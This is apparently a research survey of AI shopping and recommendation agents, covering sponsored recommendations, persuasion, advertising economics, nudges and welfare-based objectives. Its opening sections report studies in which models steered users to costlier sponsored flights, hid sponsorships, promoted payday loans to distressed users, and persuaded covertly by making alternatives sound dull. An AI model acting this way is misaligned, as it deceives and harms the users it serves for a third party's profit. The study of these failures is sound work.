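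Wu and colleagues modelled this trade-off in a follow-up test, in which they stated the user's wealth and the commission rate. A flight that costs *c* is worth *V* − *c*/*w* to a user with wealth *w*, so an extra $700 matters less to someone rich. The company earns a share *r* of the price. Writing *c*ₛ for the sponsored price and *c*ₙ for the other, the log-odds that the model recommends the sponsored flight are:

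*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend sponsored flights, *β* is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the commission. Most models responded to the cost to the user, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

A rich user who is overcharged gets nothing for her extra $700, even though the formula gives that loss little weight. Some models also recommended the expensive flight to users who could afford only the cheaper one, and the models did this 21% of the time on average.

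The harmful service was a payday loan, a short-term, high-cost loan that can trap borrowers in debt. The user described serious money problems, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote certain lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of trials. It also hardly ever oversold sponsored flights, but when it brought one up, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Good behaviour in one of these situations therefore doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in another.

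Developers have since replaced the leading models in this test, and the newer ones may behave differently. We can't assume they behave better, because the trend with model size varied by developer. Larger Claude and Gemini models favoured users more than smaller ones did, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured them less.

### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests in May on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models that Wu and colleagues had not tested, two of them released in 2026, and the other two were OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The main result held up. The models recommended the sponsored flight about half the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten open-weight models also recommended it more often to users who seemed richer.

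Maier and colleagues then tried adding a short request to the user's message.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
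| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the evidence for the table, which Maier and colleagues didn't test alone. The successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. A rule like this also suits flights better than dinner, where the cheapest meal is often not the one the user wants. And if the operator has already removed the café from the list, the table won't include it either.

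Payday loans remained a problem, with the open models promoting a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues tested their requests only on the flight task, but they doubt that such requests would help here, since someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around. They counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning. They read 30 replies and estimated that the resulting error was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low.

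The exact percentages in both papers depend on how the researchers scored the replies. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same flight recommendations, and the share counted as sponsored was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. The models' classifications differed even more on whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship. But by all three models' counts, the table request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

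### How people respond to a chatbot that sells

These experiments measured what models recommend, but users could ignore the recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether users follow such recommendations, with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each participant picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored.

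After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
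| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have given about 20%, so putting a book first made little difference. Talking to a chatbot instead of searching made no significant difference either. The large effect came from persuasion. The warning and labels didn't reduce it significantly, perhaps because people saw that a book was sponsored but didn't realise the chatbot's reasons for recommending it were part of the promotion.

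The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the alternatives sound dull. They added caveats to books that weren't sponsored, or described them in a flat sentence or two. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but superlatives about the sponsored book had no such link. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that an audit should also examine how an agent describes unsponsored options.

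The experiment doesn't show that the persuaded participants ended up worse off. The researchers let everyone swap the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the books were free, and the sponsored ones in the chats were drawn from the closest matches to what the reader had asked for. A reader who left with a different novel may have lost very little, whereas the sponsored flight cost hundreds of dollars more for much the same journey.

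When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently minded being steered, or trusted their choice less once they knew.

An operator that trains on user ratings could also learn to make its ads harder to notice. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgments from people comparing answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People tended to like an answer less when its ad was in a more visible position. They preferred labelled ads nearer the end of the answer, which is roughly where OpenAI puts its ads.

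### Misaligned, or obedient to the wrong party?

A model that sells a user an overpriced flight because its operator asked it to favour that airline isn't necessarily misaligned. Developers train these models in large part to follow operators' instructions. We wouldn't call a shop assistant disloyal for recommending the shop's own brand. Unlike in Gabriel's list of targets, the operator and the user here want different things from the same model.

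Several results fit the view that the models were following instructions. If they had adopted the company's profit as their own goal, they should have recommended the sponsored option more often when the commission was higher. When Maier and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recommended the sponsored flight to a user with $5,000 71% of the time at a commission of 1%, 70% at 10% and 71% at 20%. Models also mostly stopped recommending the sponsored option when the user gave them a clear rule. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party a shopping agent is told to represent, and concluded that the assigned role itself biases the agent towards sponsored products.

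In a more recent result from Li's test of questions, a newer OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was instructed to remain helpful. It still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of 40 cases, and the recommendations didn't change. Information about the operator's interest wasn't enough to make it slant its questions, at least in this simple task.

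Obedience to the operator doesn't fully explain these results, though. The instruction about payday lenders applied only when promoting them was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that promoted them to nearly everyone in distress was also following the instruction badly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest. The instruction to favour certain airlines also didn't require the models to keep quiet about the sponsorship.

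The user paid $700 too much whatever the reason, but the reason affects who should fix the problem. If the model was only following the operator's instructions, the operator should change them, since the same model could serve her well on another website. Wu and colleagues therefore argue for holding websites accountable as well as the companies that make the models. If a model recommends predatory loans against its instructions, its developer has to change the model.

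The user's reasonable expectations also matter. Someone chatting on an airline's website probably realises the assistant works for the airline. The dinner user is more likely to think of a personal agent as hers. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. Salvi and colleagues' findings on labels suggest that the second option is difficult, because people who had seen a warning still mostly chose what the chatbot was selling.

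All these experiments introduced the commercial interest through an instruction to the model. An agent that had learned in training to favour sponsors would do so without an instruction, so users and auditors could not point to one as evidence.

### Advertising and free access

The main argument for advertising is that somebody has to pay for the service. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. Ads that fund a better free assistant could help someone with little money more than a subscription she can't afford.

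Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, examine this argument with a model of a single company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising of each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, from 0 to 1, and the company can't tell who is who. If it improves its cheapest plan, some users of the expensive plan will be tempted to switch, so it has to cut the expensive plan's price to keep them. The company therefore counts a user who values quality at *θ* as worth only her "virtual value":

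*θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*)

A user's virtual value is *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*), where *θ* is how much the user values quality, *F*(*θ*) is the share of users who value it at *θ* or less, and *f*(*θ*) is the density of users at *θ*. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for the lower half. A company that sold only subscriptions would offer these users nothing useful, although they would benefit from the service and might pay something for it.

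Advertising can make it profitable to serve some users, but it may leave others worse off. Ji and colleagues find that when a company offers ad-free plans alongside plans with some ads, the middle plans get worse. Ad-free subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Some users on the plans with the most ads gain, while those on the middle and ad-free plans lose. A limit on advertising can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit, because it keeps some of the income that pays for the service.

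The model assumes only one company, but competitors could stop a company from raising prices. It also assumes that ads make the assistant less useful, because its answers are biased, or because users trust it less or share less information with it. That seems likely for an assistant that promotes products in its advice, but less likely for one that shows a labelled ad below its answer.

The case for free access therefore supports some kinds of advertising better than others. OpenAI reached a rate of $1 billion a year with ads that it says stay out of the answers, so advertising can raise substantial money without corrupting advice. But an operator might want to go further, because in Salvi and colleagues' study, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books sold more than twice as many of them as one that only listed them first.

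### How far reputation limits abuse

An operator that steers its users badly may lose them. Wu and colleagues accept that a platform's survival often depends on whether users have a good experience, and that people who find its ads unhelpful may come to distrust all of its recommendations. Fewer people kept their books after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, which is some evidence that hidden promotion can hurt the operator once users learn about it.

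That cost depends on how many people notice. Suppose the dinner agent's operator earns $2 from each order it steers to the noodle bar, and loses $10 in future profit whenever a user notices and leaves. If everyone who notices leaves, steering is profitable when fewer than one in five users notice. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 22% of participants noticed some bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 15% did when it had instructions to hide its persuasion. With these invented profits, reputation would deter open persuasion but not hidden persuasion. In practice, many people who noticed would probably stay, which would weaken the deterrent.

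Journalists, researchers and competitors can expose steering that individual users miss, for example by testing whether an agent's recommendations change with the commission. Exposure could do a lot of damage to a company with a billion users, but less to a small booking site running the same model, which fewer people are likely to test.

Maier and colleagues also expect competition to help. When air fares became hard to compare, sites such as Skyscanner and Kayak appeared, and similar services could check what an assistant recommends. This would limit how much extra a sponsored flight could cost, if users consulted these services and the services didn't favour their own sponsors. But people delegate shopping to an agent partly to avoid comparing options, and the borrower with money troubles may take out the loan before comparing any others.

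## Advising the user or deciding for the user

Suppose the dinner agent has accurate information about its user's tastes and takes no commission. It could advise her by offering a shortlist, or decide for her by putting one dinner in the basket. Advice leaves the final choice to her, which seems more respectful. The shortlist still influences that choice, so she can end up worse off even if the agent has ranked every dinner correctly.

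Amazon's assistant Rufus answers questions and recommends products, while Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket and make routine purchases. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) compare advising buyers with deciding for them, using an economic model in which the AI ranks products only by how good they are for the buyer.

### A model of shortlists and direct selection

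Three firms sell a premium, a middling and a budget version of a product, and an online shop's own pages show only two of them. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality. A buyer who values each unit of quality at *θ* gains

*θq* − *p*

from a product of quality *q* at price *p*. When she compares two products, however, she gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, which is the one on which the products differ more in proportion to their average. She multiplies the other attribute by *δ*, a number between ½ and 1. If price stands out, a product therefore seems to offer her only *δθq* − *p*.

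The AI can find all three products and knows how much the user values quality. Under "assistance", it shows her the two products that would benefit her most, and she compares them with her usual bias. Under "delegation", it selects the best product and she only approves the purchase. The firms know which mode the shop uses and set their prices accordingly.

### When a better offer leads to a worse choice

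An invented example shows how a correct shortlist can do harm. A user regularly pays $6 for a grain bowl that is worth $10 to her, a gain of $4. The only alternative in her app is a $4 sandwich that is worth $5 to her. The bowl is twice as good and costs only 50% more, so quality stands out and she buys it.

She then starts using an agent, which finds the bowl for $5 and shortlists it beside a soup that is worth $5 to her and costs $2. The bowl is still twice as good, but it now costs two and a half times as much as the soup. Price stands out, so she gives quality half weight.

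| Dinner | Worth to her | Price | Real gain | Gain as it seems to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain bowl | $10 | $5 | $5 | $5 − $5 = $0 |
| Soup | $5 | $2 | $3 | $2.50 − $2 = $0.50 |

She picks the soup and gains $3, a dollar less than she gained before she had the agent, even though the agent recommended the best dinner and that dinner had become cheaper.

Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. In their main case, the shop's own pages show the premium and budget versions, and the assistant adds a mid-range one. The paradox affects a buyer who used to buy the premium version, switches to the mid-range one because its lower price catches her attention, and loses more in quality than she saves. This can happen only if the mid-range firm sets its price low enough to compete for both thrifty and demanding buyers. If it charges more and gives up on the thrifty ones, no premium buyer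 switches. In these cases, unlike in the dinner example, price stands out with or without the AI, but the premium version looks like worse value beside the mid-range one than it did beside the budget one.

In a numerical example from the paper's proofs, the paradox leaves about 0.8% of consumers worse off than they were without AI. The model's formulas imply that these consumers are among the nearly 7% who switch from the premium version to the middling one. All of the switchers would have done better to buy the premium version at its new, lower price. The worst-hit consumer loses less than 2% of her former gain, and consumers as a whole gain about 14% more than they did without AI. Most of the harm in this example is therefore missed savings, which would not show up in a comparison with consumers' gains before AI.

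The result also assumes that the unbiased weights are the buyer's real ones. This assumption is open to Infante and colleagues' objection to preference purification.

### Should the agent drop the second option?

The agent in the dinner example could prevent the mistake by showing only the grain bowl. With no other dish beside it to make its price stand out, the user would probably buy it and gain $5. But this is close to deciding for her, because although she can still refuse the bowl, she can't choose a soup she hasn't been shown.

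Showing the soup also protects her if the agent is wrong about what she wants. Suppose she isn't very hungry on some evenings, and the bowl is then worth only $5 to her, while the soup is still worth $5. The agent can't tell which evenings these are. If it shows only the bowl, she gains $5 when she is hungry and nothing when she isn't. If it shows both, she picks the soup every time and gains $3. Showing only the bowl is therefore better on average if she is hungry on more than 60% of evenings. This problem doesn't arise in Guo and colleagues' model, because their AI always knows what the buyer wants.

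The agent could instead put the old sandwich back on the list in place of the soup. Quality would stand out again, and she would pick the bowl. Similarly, when the kitchenware shop Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose. Guo and colleagues leave this kind of "choice-aware" assistant to future research. Such an assistant would help the user by replacing a good alternative with a bad one, which she might resent if she found out. An operator could also use the same technique to sell her noodles.

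The agent would be more open if it kept both dinners and helped her compare them, for example by reminding her how much more she usually enjoys the bowl. She could still choose the soup, and she would know why the agent had put the bowl first.

### What delegation does to prices

Buyers who give too little weight to quality can choose the wrong product. If prices stay fixed, delegating the choice to an AI removes this mistake, because the AI compares the products and picks the best one. But if many buyers delegate, firms change their prices. Buyers who underweight quality are unwilling to pay much for it, which holds prices down. An AI that gives quality its full weight lets firms charge more.

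Where the paradox can arise, the formulas imply that every consumer buys the same version in both modes but pays less when she chooses from a shortlist. In the numerical example, every product costs about 19% more under delegation than under assistance, and the premium version costs 2% more than it did without AI. Consumers as a whole still gain from delegation, but by about 7% instead of 14%. Those whom the paradox harmed are no better off, because at the higher premium price the middling version really is their best choice.

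In this model, delegating is still the better choice for one user among millions, since her decision alone won't change prices. Prices rise when everyone delegates. Where Guo and colleagues could compare the two modes, the shop earned at least as much from delegation as from assistance, so it has a reason to encourage delegation even when shortlists would be better for consumers.

### Agents respond to nudges too

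In the model, the AI itself chooses without bias. Real agents shop on pages that companies designed to influence people, and those designs can influence agents too.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 simulated shoppers in an online grocery. They ran the shoppers on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either switched off or set high. Each shopper chose one of two products in six categories. Some saw neutral pages, some found one product already selected, and others saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers alternated which product received the nudge, so a shopper that ignored it would choose the nudged product about half the time.

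| Page | Chose the nudged product, reasoning off | Chose the nudged product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the label, but the size of these changes varied widely between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, which is no more than chance. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini shoppers followed the label in 99% of their choices, up from 91%. Reasoning weakened defaults mainly in the larger models and strengthened the label mainly in the smaller ones.

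Following the label wasn't necessarily a mistake. The instructions didn't include the user's preferences, and if two cartons of milk look alike, it makes sense to buy the one other customers preferred. Choosing the preselected product is harder to justify, since a shop may preselect whatever it most wants to sell. An agent that reasons more seems to rely less on a cue that carries little information and more on one that looks informative, which helps the user only if the information is true.

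### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

Halimeh and colleagues adapted a 2021 experiment and report that their agents responded more strongly than the people in the original study. Other researchers have given people and agents the same task.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used a game in which players choose a basket of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. People chose a basket 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default, compared with 51% when it had no such label. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human figure. All eight models also accepted an early suggestion more often than people did (62% to 99%, against 37%). But the default tended to be a good basket, and offering it raised GPT-4o's average score from 163 to 180 points and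 people's from 161 to 175. A suggestible agent can therefore do very well when the page's designer has the user's interests at heart.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of similar products in an online shop. Adding a promotional message to a product made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose it on average, compared with 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues write that the agents' biases exceeded people's on every dimension they measured, but in their results the messages moved only eight of the 17 models more than they moved people. Some of the other models had different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, almost always chose the first product it saw.

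Some of the messages described real benefits, such as free shipping, which a good agent should take into account. The effects were also much larger when the two products had the same price and rating, at 53 points for GPT-5 and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4. A nudge between nearly equal products may do the user little harm. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a way to measure that harm in money, by varying a product's price to find the point at which it cancels out the pull of a cue. If an agent kept choosing a promoted kettle until it cost $4 more than an equally good one, the user could lose up to $4.

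Users can partly protect their agents through instructions. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user valued experts' recommendations highly, the models followed them almost without exception and largely ignored price and ratings. An instruction can therefore replace one bias with another. The negotiation experiment also showed that some users write much better instructions than others.

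Agents did about as well as people on deceptive pages. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added manipulative designs to 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided preselected extras, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious tricks, including fake reviews and guilt-inducing messages, more than 85% of the time. These results seem to conflict with the grocery experiment, in which agents nearly always followed the satisfaction label. One likely reason is that the website tasks tested whether agents kept to a user's instructions, whereas the agents in the grocery experiment had no user preferences to follow.

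These experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may be out of date. They show that delegating a choice to an agent doesn't reliably remove the influence of choice architecture, but they don't show that agents are always easier to nudge than people.

Agents' mistakes may also be more alike than people's, because millions of users can share a model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests diversification as one way to soften such market effects. Sellers may already be adapting. In Frey and Ethayarajh's data on Etsy, the shift towards listings informative to machines faded during the year after ChatGPT's release, then picked up again in late 2024,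 when ChatGPT became able to search live listings.

### When to advise and when to decide

Whether an agent should advise or decide depends partly on who is more likely to choose badly. Suppose the agent picks the wrong option with probability *a*, and the user picks the wrong one from a shortlist with probability *u*. A wrong choice costs her *L*, and choosing takes effort worth *c* to her. She does better by delegating if

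(*a* − *u*)*L* < *c*

If the agent picks the wrong dinner 15% of the time, she picks the wrong one 10% of the time, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid choosing, she should delegate whenever a wrong dinner costs her less than $10. That covers most weekday dinners. With the same error rates, if the wrong laptop would cost her $300, delegating loses her an extra $15 on average, so it is worth spending some time on a shortlist. But if the agent is more accurate than she is, as it might be with a complicated insurance policy, higher stakes strengthen the case for delegating. They also give sellers more reason to influence the agent, which could make it less accurate.

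*L* is smaller when the user can reverse the choice. A user who can swap her dinner within a few minutes risks less than one whose agent buys a non-refundable flight. But she has to notice the mistake in time, which is harder if she never saw the alternatives. An agent that decides for her could keep a short record of what it rejected and why.

The agent's accuracy depends on how much it has learned about the user's preferences. It can safely reorder the coffee she has chosen forty times, but it has much less evidence about which sofa she would like. She may not know either until she has looked at a few, in which case browsing helps her form a preference. When the agent chooses for her, its records also fill with its own choices instead of hers, so it should ask her to choose from time to time.

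Finally, people value making some choices themselves. A user might want to pick her sister's birthday present even if the agent would pick a better one. When she enjoys choosing, *c* is negative, and the agent has to be clearly more accurate than she is before delegation is worthwhile. The same user might want the agent to order dinner without asking her on a Tuesday, but enjoy reading the menus herself on a Friday.

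## Objectives and tests built around user welfare

Whether the dinner agent advises its user or decides for her, somebody has to give it a goal. Goals based on clicks, ratings or commissions leave out things that matter to her. Researchers and companies have tried to design goals that include these things, and tests of whether an agent acts in its user's interest.

### Adding survey answers to behaviour

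The simplest change is to rank items by two predictions instead of one:

score = (1 − *w*) × predicted engagement + *w* × predicted satisfaction

The operator chooses the weight *w*. Suppose a gossip video has a predicted engagement of 0.9 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.3, while a cooking lesson has 0.6 and 0.8. The gossip video ranks first on engagement alone, but the lesson overtakes it once *w* passes 0.375. The operator can't work out what *w* should be from these predictions, so it needs some other view of what is good for the user.

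Satisfaction is hard to predict because few people answer surveys. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of them. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, or at most one every 25 days from someone who watches 400 videos a day.

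Operators therefore train a model to guess the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works:

1. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests.
2. Meta converts the answers to yes or no, and reweights them to correct for differences in who gets the survey and who answers it.
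3. A small model learns to predict these answers. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions about how the user will react to the video.
4. The small model then scores every video, including those nobody has rated. Likely matches move up the feed and unlikely ones move down.

Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rule identified as matching a user's interests did match them, according to the surveys. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

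The gain in ratings is good evidence that the feed got closer to what people say interests them. The gain in engagement is harder to interpret, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, better videos and more compulsive ones both lengthen sessions. Meta counts higher engagement and retention as successes, so it has not shown that it would keep a change that pleased users but shortened their visits. The question is also only about interests, and people can be very interested in something they would rather not have watched.

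Kuaishou asks more directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and lets users say they are uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues keep part of the ranking model separate for these answers, because the far more plentiful behavioural data would otherwise outweigh them. They report that satisfaction improved in live tests.

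In a validity check, users who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual, and dissatisfied users engaged less, which shows that the answers aren't random. The surveys are more useful when they disagree with behaviour, such as when someone watches to the end but says she is dissatisfied, because her behaviour alone wouldn't reveal that.

Users answer both surveys in the middle of a session. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms instead ask about the last session at the start of the next one, by which time any impulse to keep watching has passed. Each answer then covers dozens of videos, so working out which ones the user regretted takes many more answers. This later survey also misses people who were unhappy enough not to come back.

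Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though the correlation depended on the wording of the survey and the definition of retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta's results now provide some, although retention is again a measure of use.

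### Recommending what the user will actually choose

Recommending whatever people rate highest can fail, even if ratings show what is good for them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

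In their model, each option has an enrichment value, *u*, which is what the user really wants out of it, and a temptation value, *v*, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

*λu* + (1 − *λ*)*v*

Here *λ* is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options include whatever she could do without the agent. The agent tries to maximise the enrichment of what she chooses, which may not be what it recommended.

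Suppose *λ* is 0.25 and the dinner agent can recommend either a grain bowl or a bean burger. The user's alternative is to order a beef burger herself on some evenings and to eat soup from her fridge on others.

| Dinner | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain bowl | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Bean burger | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Beef burger (her own order) | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Soup (in the fridge) | 7 | 3 | 4 |

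The grain bowl would be best for her, but she never picks it. If the agent recommends it on an evening when she would otherwise order the beef burger, she still orders the beef burger, which is worth 3 to her. If it recommends the bean burger, she orders that instead, which is worth 6. But on an evening when she would otherwise order the soup, which is worth 7, recommending the bean burger makes her switch to it. If the agent can't tell which kind of evening it is, it should recommend the bean burger only when she would otherwise order beef more than a quarter of the time.

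An extra recommendation can therefore do harm even if the user is free to ignore it. Sometimes the agent does best by suggesting something dull, or nothing, so that the user goes back to her original plan. An operator that earns money from each order would have little reason to build such an agent.

The agent also has to estimate how enriching and how tempting each option is. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If the user rates grain bowls highly but keeps ordering burgers, the agent infers that burgers are tempting and bowls enriching. But if she rates them highly because that seems respectable, the agent will mistake respectability for enrichment.

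The method did better than its rivals in simulations with 1,000 invented users, including when it had to estimate these values. When the platform's content was better than users' alternatives, even ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used 32 million real film ratings from MovieLens, but they simulated users' choices with their own model because the data don't record what people chose from a list of recommendations. The tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't test that assumption.

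Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between this system and one based on engagement. They expect users would always choose this system, because the self that makes plans would make the choice. That may be right when users are planning, but the same users might switch back to the engagement-based system later, when they are tempted.

### When the agent should say nothing

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) also want agents to hold back some recommendations. They study outings, where a bad suggestion costs the user a journey as well as a disappointing meal. The net value of an outing is her enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. They propose two tests, and an agent using either one would suggest only outings that pass it:

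- **Positive utility.** The chance that the outing leaves her no worse off than staying at home must be at least some threshold, *α*.
- **Regret.** The expected gap between this outing and her best option must be no more than some tolerance.

Suppose a restaurant across town has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth 2, and the trip costs her 6. Her net gain is either 4 or −4, so the restaurant passes the first test only if *α* is 0.7 or less. A café round the corner is certain to give her a net gain of 6. The restaurant's expected gain is 1.6, so its expected regret is 4.4, and an agent with a low tolerance for regret would suggest the café.

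Uğurel and Yabe describe the regret test as a comparison with what the user would have chosen herself, but their formula compares the outing with the best available option, which is a much stricter standard. With fifty uncertain restaurants, one will usually turn out to be superb, so any single suggestion has a high expected regret. The agent might then stay silent even when its suggestion would be much better than her own choice.

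The tests also act only as a filter. Among the outings that pass, the agent still picks the one with the highest engagement-based score.

Uğurel and Yabe test these rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a person would have experienced without a recommendation. They add that withholding recommendations at random would raise ethical and commercial concerns. But Facebook and Instagram switched some users to roughly chronological feeds for three months, so companies can run such experiments. With its user's consent, a dinner agent could withhold recommendations on a few randomly chosen evenings and ask her the next morning how dinner was.

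### Goals that the user sets

The user could also set the agent's goal herself. She might tell the dinner agent to favour healthy food from Monday to Thursday, leave Fridays alone and ask again in three months. The agent would then try to carry out her plan, and the operator wouldn't need a theory of her welfare.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes three principles for such agents, with a focus on augmented and virtual reality. Transparency means the user can see how the agent is influencing her and why. Adaptivity means its support changes as she does and fades when she no longer needs it. Negotiability means she can refuse, change or reverse what it does.

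Each principle guards against a form of manipulation that philosophers have described. Transparency makes it harder to trick the user, and negotiability makes it harder to pressure her. Adaptivity is meant to strengthen her judgement so that the agent doesn't bypass it.

One of Piumsomboon's examples is a calendar that gently highlights the weeks a user has set aside for recovery and prompts her to confirm before she schedules something on a rest day. The dinner agent could similarly put the grain bowl first with the note "First because of your weekday plan. Change or turn off." The user would then know that the agent was nudging her, in which direction, and on whose instructions.

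*Self++* is a design blueprint, so it gives reasons for these features but doesn't measure whether they help. Evidence from other products is mixed. Users often make little use of the controls platforms give them, and labels did not significantly reduce how well Salvi and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people. But those chatbots were selling something the user hadn't asked for. A user may still follow a visible nudge towards her own goal because she agrees with it.

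The hardest part is deciding what counts as a revision of the plan. If a user types "forget the plan, get me a burger" one night, she may have changed her mind, or this may be the kind of temptation the plan was meant to help her resist. The agent could order the burger but leave the plan in place until she confirms the change the next day. That respects both decisions, but it makes the plan easy to break. A user who wanted a stricter agent could ask for a delay before each burger order, as long as she could also remove the delay.

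### Agents that ask questions

A user can set a goal only if she has some idea what she wants. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that agents should help people work this out by asking questions, as Socrates did, rather than nudging them towards an answer.

Koralus starts from a dilemma. Modern life demands more decisions than people can handle well, so refusing help would leave them less able to pursue their aims. But if an agent frames all their choices, the priorities that shape their lives will increasingly come from somewhere else, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". He also worries about the effect on society, because people learn a lot from each other's different attempts. If one system steers millions of users towards the same wrong answer, fewer of them will discover the mistake.

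Sunstein would reply that some nudge is unavoidable, but Koralus argues that designers can avoid setting a default by making people choose, and that many choices come out about the same however they are worded. He also cites a 2022 analysis by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, which found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But weak nudges would also be less of a threat, and the finding is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of defaults such as automatic pension enrolment. Koralus accepts that some defaults have to remain, because people don't have enough attention to decide everything.

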